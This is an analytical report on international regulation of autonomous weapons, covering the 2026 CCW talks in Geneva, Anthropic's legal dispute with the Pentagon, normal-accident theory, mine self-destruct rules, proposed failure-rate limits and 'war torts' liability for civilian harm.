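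In a public statement that February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence. This claim is weaker than Scharre's because it implies that a reliable enough model would remove the objection. Perrow's theory would still apply to a reliable model in a complex and fast-moving force, and if many weapons used the same model, they would share its remaining flaws.

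The courts have ruled on the government's treatment of Anthropic, but not on whether Claude is safe to use in weapons. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

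The June memorandum requires that no company be able to disable or alter a military AI system without the government's approval. The concern behind this rule is reasonable, because if a company could switch off a weapon's software, a commercial dispute or a hacked account could disable the weapon in the middle of a battle. But a contract that keeps a model out of autonomous weapons altogether does not create this danger, because no such weapon would depend on the model.

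The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Suppliers often know a model's weaknesses before its users do. If they expect to lose their contracts for raising doubts about a weapon, some will keep quiet, and the officials who review the weapon will have less information.

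## International rules: bans, limits and liability for accidents

The American directive binds only American forces, and the Pentagon can change or waive it. A faulty weapon may kill people in other countries, who have no say in the rules that govern it. Many governments therefore want an international agreement. They have pursued one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that bans or restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

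### The Geneva conference of November 2026

In October 2026 the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed that the parties negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons and finish a draft by 2028. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to five for negotiations, with nine abstentions. According to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

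The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and a clear majority supported the Peruvian proposal. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how those two countries then weakened it. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the draft mandate read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

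The conference gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft the instrument. The legal news site Jurist reported that the parties will decide only afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". Løvold, who clearly favours a treaty, concluded that states serious about one will have to pursue it elsewhere.

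The UN vote overstates support for a treaty, because the resolution asked only for "an instrument", which need not be binding. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, gives a lower figure of 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. The number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft has grown, though, from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

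The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a machine-generated transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, records the positions of both opponents, Russia and the United States. Russia argued that existing law fully covers these weapons, that they could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The United States wanted several more years to work out how existing law applies, with subgroups on technical questions and voluntary exchanges of national practice. At the conference itself, the United States favoured voluntary norms over a treaty.

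### What the drafts say about accidents

On 4 September 2026 the same group of experts adopted, by consensus, a list of elements that an instrument might contain. It covers any combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and lethally attack a target without a human operator intervening. The legal scholar Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", but the new text only requires them to operate together. In a military network, one sensor may find a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and a third unit may attack. The combination can change from one attack to the next, so lawyers may not be able to say in advance what belongs to the weapon.

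Sari thinks this could extend legal reviews to equipment that is not a weapon, and doubts that the negotiators intended that. The broader scope would help prevent normal accidents, because reviews of single weapons miss failures that arise when weapons interact.

*Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December by the group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), shows what rules on accidents might look like. It prohibited the use of autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. The group adopted a different text nine months later.

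Perrow's theory makes that provision harder to apply. If nobody can foresee how the parts of a complex weapon will interact, then on a strict reading nobody can anticipate its effects, and every such weapon is illegal. Few governments would accept this, since any weapon can malfunction. A more practical reading requires commanders to know the worst that could happen, even if they can't foresee the cause. They can know this for a drone with one warhead and a range of 5 km, but hardly for 200 networked drones that search a province all day.

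The December draft also said that states should restrict "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that the group had recommended most of these limits before. The draft treated the number of engagements as part of the scale of an operation rather than a property of one weapon, so negotiators could turn it into a cap on the damage a whole fleet can do, which the American directive lacks.

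Another provision would have kept the weapons within "a defined perimeter". States would also have been expected to ensure that people could deactivate them "in a timely manner", "and/or" that the weapons could destroy or disable themselves. The "and/or" would have allowed a drone that nobody could deactivate, provided it eventually shut itself down. None of these provisions contains a number. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a later draft, from July 2026, required targeting functions to be "adequately predictable and reliable". Each state would have decided for itself what "adequately" meant.

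Some provisions were cut in the last days. On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. He explained, in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. After the group adopted the report, France listed subjects that were still missing, including legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission, and technical standards for tests. These gaps are serious for weapons whose software changes every few weeks.

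The December draft was also weak on learning from accidents. It required states to investigate incidents and report them internally, but only if the incidents might involve a violation of the law of war. The Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 probably did not violate that law, and near misses seldom involve a violation.

### Ban, restrict or rely on existing law

Perrow would abandon some technologies, restrict others, and tolerate and improve the rest. Proposals for regulating autonomous weapons fall into much the same categories, but only some of the arguments for them concern accidents.

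Human Rights Watch called for a ban on all fully autonomous weapons in *Losing Humanity* (2012) and helped found Stop Killer Robots soon afterwards. The coalition now wants to ban weapons that target people and weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, and to regulate the rest. In *Box IV* (2026), it asked negotiators to make the draft's rules on testing and training legally binding, which would matter only if some autonomous weapons stayed legal.

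The campaign's central moral objection is to what it calls digital dehumanisation, in which a machine reduces a person to sensor data and kills on that basis. This objection applies even when the machine correctly attacks an enemy soldier. By contrast, the campaign's warnings about racial bias and its claim that machines cannot tell civilians from fighters are about errors, which better engineering might fix.

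The moral objection and the accident argument also count against different weapons. The campaign would still object to a sentry gun that never misidentified anyone, even though the gun would pass Scharre's test. A radar-hunting drone that attacks only equipment raises little concern about human dignity, but it is the kind of weapon Scharre worried about most.

The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict all others to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a machine could attack people without a serious risk of hitting civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender. This argument about error doesn't depend on Perrow's theory, because the errors are foreseeable. The Red Cross also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of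 such weapons, and perfect reliability would make that problem worse.

Its reason for the restriction on objects is closer to the accident argument. A civilian bus becomes a legitimate target while it carries soldiers, and stops being one when they get off. A weapon launched while the soldiers are aboard may destroy the bus after it has filled with civilians, even though the software recognised the bus correctly. A tank remains a military target, so outdated information about it is less dangerous. The Red Cross complained that this restriction had appeared in earlier drafts but was missing by July 2026.

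Diplomats call a combination of bans and restrictions the two-tier approach. The British campaign group Article 36 (2025) thought this structure had wide support, but that support partly hides disagreement over what to ban. The bans in the December draft mostly covered weapons that the law of war already prohibits, such as inherently indiscriminate ones, while the Red Cross wants a ban that goes beyond existing law. The Red Cross called the prohibitions in the July draft essential and the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, but said that the lack of a ban on weapons that target people seriously weakened the draft.

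The second tier depends most on the accident argument. If autonomous weapons almost never failed, there would be much less reason to limit their search area, flight time or number of attacks. These limits don't address the moral objection to autonomous weapons firing at people, because the weapons could still do so within the limits.

The United States, Russia and some others would rely on existing law and good national practice. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey joined the consensus in September on the understanding that the report creates no new obligations and does not require constant human control. India, which wants more deliberation, warned against stigmatising new technology. The case for this position is stronger than its critics allow. Navies have used the Phalanx for over 40 years without a special treaty, and Russia's claim that such weapons could reduce harm may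 be true on average.

But existing law addresses accidents only indirectly. Commanders must take feasible precautions, and states that belong to the relevant treaty must review new weapons, but the law sets no acceptable rate of error and does not require states to share what they learn from accidents. Each government judges its own weapons, usually in secret. Relying on existing law therefore means trusting armed forces to manage the danger themselves, and the US Army's failure to act on warnings about Patriot is a reason to doubt that they will.

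### Mines that must disarm themselves

Governments have regulated weapon failures before. A naval mine is a very simple autonomous weapon, because once laid, it attacks any ship that touches it. Russia and Japan laid many mines in their war of 1904–05, and some broke loose and drifted for years. China, which had been neutral, told the Hague peace conference of 1907 that the mines had killed five or six hundred of its people, mostly in fishing boats and small trading vessels.

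The conference responded with a convention that identified weapons beyond control as the problem and set a time limit for them. Later treaties added percentages and a limit on numbers.

| Treaty | Weapon | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Hague Convention VIII, 1907 | Unanchored contact mines | Harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control |
| The same | Anchored contact mines | Harmless as soon as they break loose |
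| The same | Torpedoes | Harmless once they miss |
| CCW Amended Protocol II, 1996 | Antipersonnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery | At most 10 per cent fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most 1 in 1,000 still work after 120 days |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | Bomblets that find their own targets | Allowed if there are fewer than ten to a munition, each weighs over 4 kg and attacks a single object, and each can destroy and deactivate itself electronically |

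The 1907 convention applied only if every country in a war had joined, so it did not formally bind anyone in the First World War. Its principle would still suit drones, but its one-hour limit would be too long. A mine drifting at 4 km an hour travels 4 km in that time, while a drone flying at 180 km an hour covers the same distance in 80 seconds. A modern version would have to limit distance as well as time.

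Amended Protocol II shows that the major powers can accept numerical limits, since the United States, Russia and China are all parties. It requires two mechanisms. One blows up the mine, and if that fails, the other makes it inert, usually because a battery runs down. If the first fails in 10 per cent of mines and the second independently fails in 1 per cent, the share still working is

0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

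which is exactly the limit of one in 1,000. If an army scatters 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 may remain after a month but no more than ten should work after four.

The United States already made such mines in 1996, so the limits required little change from it, and other states could postpone compliance for up to nine years. Governments that found the protocol too weak wrote a separate treaty in 1997 that banned antipersonnel mines completely. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, have since left it. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated outside the CCW could be much stronger, but it would face the same problems of major powers staying out and members leaving.

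The Red Cross modelled its proposed ban on this experience. The ban would cover autonomous weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The 1997 treaty defines an antipersonnel mine in almost the same words.

### A maximum failure rate for autonomous weapons

A treaty limit on how often an autonomous weapon may attack the wrong target, such as once in 10,000 encounters, would be close to meaningless. A state could lower its rate by counting easy encounters, as the different figures for Patriot show. The rate would also change with the terrain and the enemy's tricks, and to check it, inspectors would need to know what every target really was.

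A mine's self-destruct mechanism is much easier to regulate, because it does nearly the same thing wherever the mine lies, and a mine that still works on day 121 has failed. Even so, tests of such mechanisms can mislead. In 2006 Israel fired M85 bomblets with self-destruct fuses into Lebanon. Their makers had claimed that less than 1 per cent would fail, but King, Dullum and Østern, in *M85: An Analysis of Reliability* (2007), estimated from unexploded bomblets on the ground that about 10 per cent had.

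Negotiators could instead set a maximum failure rate for the mechanism that stops an autonomous weapon. For example, they could require that no more than one weapon in 1,000 can still attack a minute after its permitted time ends or it leaves its permitted area. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure, but they could test one drone's shut-off repeatedly with a dummy warhead. If the weapon had two independent mechanisms, as the mines do, about 30 trials of one and 300 of the other would be enough to support failure limits of 10 and 1 per cent, which together amount to one in 1,000.

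Those smaller numbers hold only if the mechanisms are independent. If both rely on the same satellite navigation signal, an enemy can defeat both by jamming it. A shared software error could disable the shut-off in every weapon at once. The rule should therefore require at least one mechanism that uses neither the targeting software nor a radio signal, such as a timer that cuts the power.

Amended Protocol II has no inspectors. Parties report to each other every year and consult over complaints, so a state largely certifies its own mines. An agreement on autonomous weapons would probably work the same way at first. Rivals could still collect some evidence in war. If a drone attacked an hour after its permitted flight time ended, they could see that it had broken the rule, and its wreckage might contain the timer. They could not easily tell whether its software would confuse a tractor with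 a tank.

### Why accidental killings are rarely war crimes

Limits reduce the number of accidents, but some accidents will still kill people. War-crimes law offers the victims' families little, because it punishes people who meant to do wrong or knew that they were doing it. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, or to launch any attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. Some international courts have also convicted people for recklessness, but ordinary carelessness is generally not enough for a conviction.

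In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew had taken off without a full briefing, part of their communications equipment had failed, and they had moved off course to avoid a suspected missile. When they entered the target's coordinates, their sensors pointed to an empty field, so they chose a nearby building that seemed to match the description. The US military disciplined 16 people but decided that there had been no war crime because nobody had known that the building was a hospital. It offered $6,000 for each person killed.

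Autonomy would make such cases more common by removing the person whose state of mind a court could examine. Commanders can be guilty of crimes they should have prevented their subordinates from committing, but a machine cannot commit a crime, so this rule does not cover what it does. Prosecutors could still charge someone who sent a weapon into a town knowing that it would kill civilians.

Rare failures create a stranger problem. Suppose that a drone has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing civilians by mistake on each flight, and that an army sends out 3,000 of them over a year. The chance of at least one such killing is

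1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

A general who approves a drone programme can be nearly sure that it will kill civilians, even though the officer launching any one drone has little reason to expect that it will. Because a criminal court would look at the particular attack, it would probably find nobody guilty. This would leave a gap in criminal liability for accidents that are inevitable in Perrow's sense.

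### War torts

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed filling this gap with compensation. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim damages, and it does not require a guilty mind. In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), she argued that states should be liable for serious violations of the law of war by their autonomous weapons, even if no individual is to blame. Her later article, *War Torts* (2022), proposes that states pay for civilian harm from any weapon, whether or not the attack was lawful.

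The broader version matters because many accidents happen without anyone breaking the law. If a commander took every feasible precaution and the weapon hit a bus because of a combination of faults nobody could have foreseen, many lawyers would say the state had broken no law. The 2016 version might then leave the passengers' families without compensation.

Families have few other ways to get compensation. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives of some of the victims sued the American government and the companies that built the Aegis system. An appeals court dismissed the case in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). American law bars claims against the government over combat activities, and the court extended that protection to the companies. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

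International law already makes states liable without fault in some cases. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, however careful the state was. A nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, and the Soviet Union eventually paid three million Canadian dollars.

This kind of liability suits normal accidents particularly well. A rule based on negligence makes an army pay only if it was careless, so an army that tests its weapons properly can ignore the accidents that remain. If it has to pay for those too, it has a reason to fly fewer missions over towns as well as to test more. How strong a reason depends on the amount. Suppose again that a drone has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a mistaken attack on each flight, and that such an attack kills ten people. At $300,000 a death, the sum the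 United States paid for each wage-earner on the Iranian airliner, the expected cost is

0.001 × 10 × $300,000 = $3,000 per flight

An army that cared only about money would spend up to $1,500 a flight to halve the risk, but no more than $30 if it paid the Kunduz rate of $6,000 a death.

One of the better objections to the proposal is that armies do not care only about money. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson argued in *Making Government Pay* (2000) that governments respond to political consequences more than financial costs, since taxpayers provide the money. A defence ministry at war might treat compensation as a minor expense. But public claims would also have a political effect, because they would reveal accidents that armed forces now keep secret.

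Critics could also object that wealthy states would buy the right to kill civilians. Crootof replies that war torts would exist alongside war crimes, as civil and criminal law do within a country, so payment would not excuse anyone who committed a crime. Any version limited to autonomous weapons has a worse problem. If an army has to pay when a drone kills by mistake but not when a pilot does, it may send the pilot even if the pilot makes more mistakes. The 2022 version avoids this by covering all weapons.

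Victims would find it difficult to prove their claims. In Ukraine both sides fly drones with similar parts, so a family may be unable to show whose drone hit their house. A state could also blame the enemy for jamming or deceiving its weapon. Under strict liability, that excuse would not matter once a claims commission knew who had launched the drone, but the commission would need flight records to find out, and armies have strong reasons to withhold them.

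The war torts proposal also covers only civilians. It would have excluded the airmen whom Patriot crews killed in 2003, so a liability scheme could give armies little new reason to prevent friendly fire, though they already have a strong reason to avoid killing their own troops.

The most serious obstacle is that the states that fight most would pay the most and can refuse to join. Governments that rejected the word "negotiate" in November are unlikely to accept unlimited liability. A group of willing states could start with a fund for victims of their own weapons. The fund would help some families and test whether paying for accidents changes how armies behave.

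### Maas's lessons for regulators

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas applied Perrow's theory of normal accidents to AI regulation in *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (2018). He argued that even narrow AI systems are prone to these accidents because they are often opaque, networked, and used in competitive settings, so errors can spread before anyone detects them. He concluded that large cascading failures are inevitable, but that regulators can still learn from the conditions that produce them.

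Maas's main lesson is that regulators should consider both how well a system works and how and where people use it. For autonomous weapons, this favours rules on how the weapons are connected, how much time people have to stop them and how many are used together. A certificate for the targeting software would cover none of these. Such rules also need to be international because of the competition Maas emphasises. An army that slows its weapons down to give people time to intervene puts itself at a disadvantage unless its rivals do the same.

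Maas drew three further lessons from nuclear weapons in *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019). Shared norms can slow the spread of a weapon even when states have strong reasons to want it. Organised groups of experts can prepare the way for agreements between governments. Because many military AI systems will remain prone to normal accidents, promises of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate.

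That last conclusion is a problem for the Geneva talks, where human control is the one principle that Russia, the United States and the Red Cross all endorse. The Gettysburg shootdown supports Maas, since a captain with full control fired at friendly jets. But "largely inadequate" is too strong if control includes the power to stop a weapon after its first mistake. His criticism would apply to a treaty that merely requires human control, but not to one that also sets how quickly people must be able to stop the weapons and how many they may release before then.

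His point about experts is more encouraging. American and Soviet scientists discussed arms control for years before their governments signed the first agreements, and came to share an understanding of what made nuclear weapons dangerous. The technical subgroups that the United States asked for in September could build a similar understanding of autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028, although governments could easily use them to delay a treaty.
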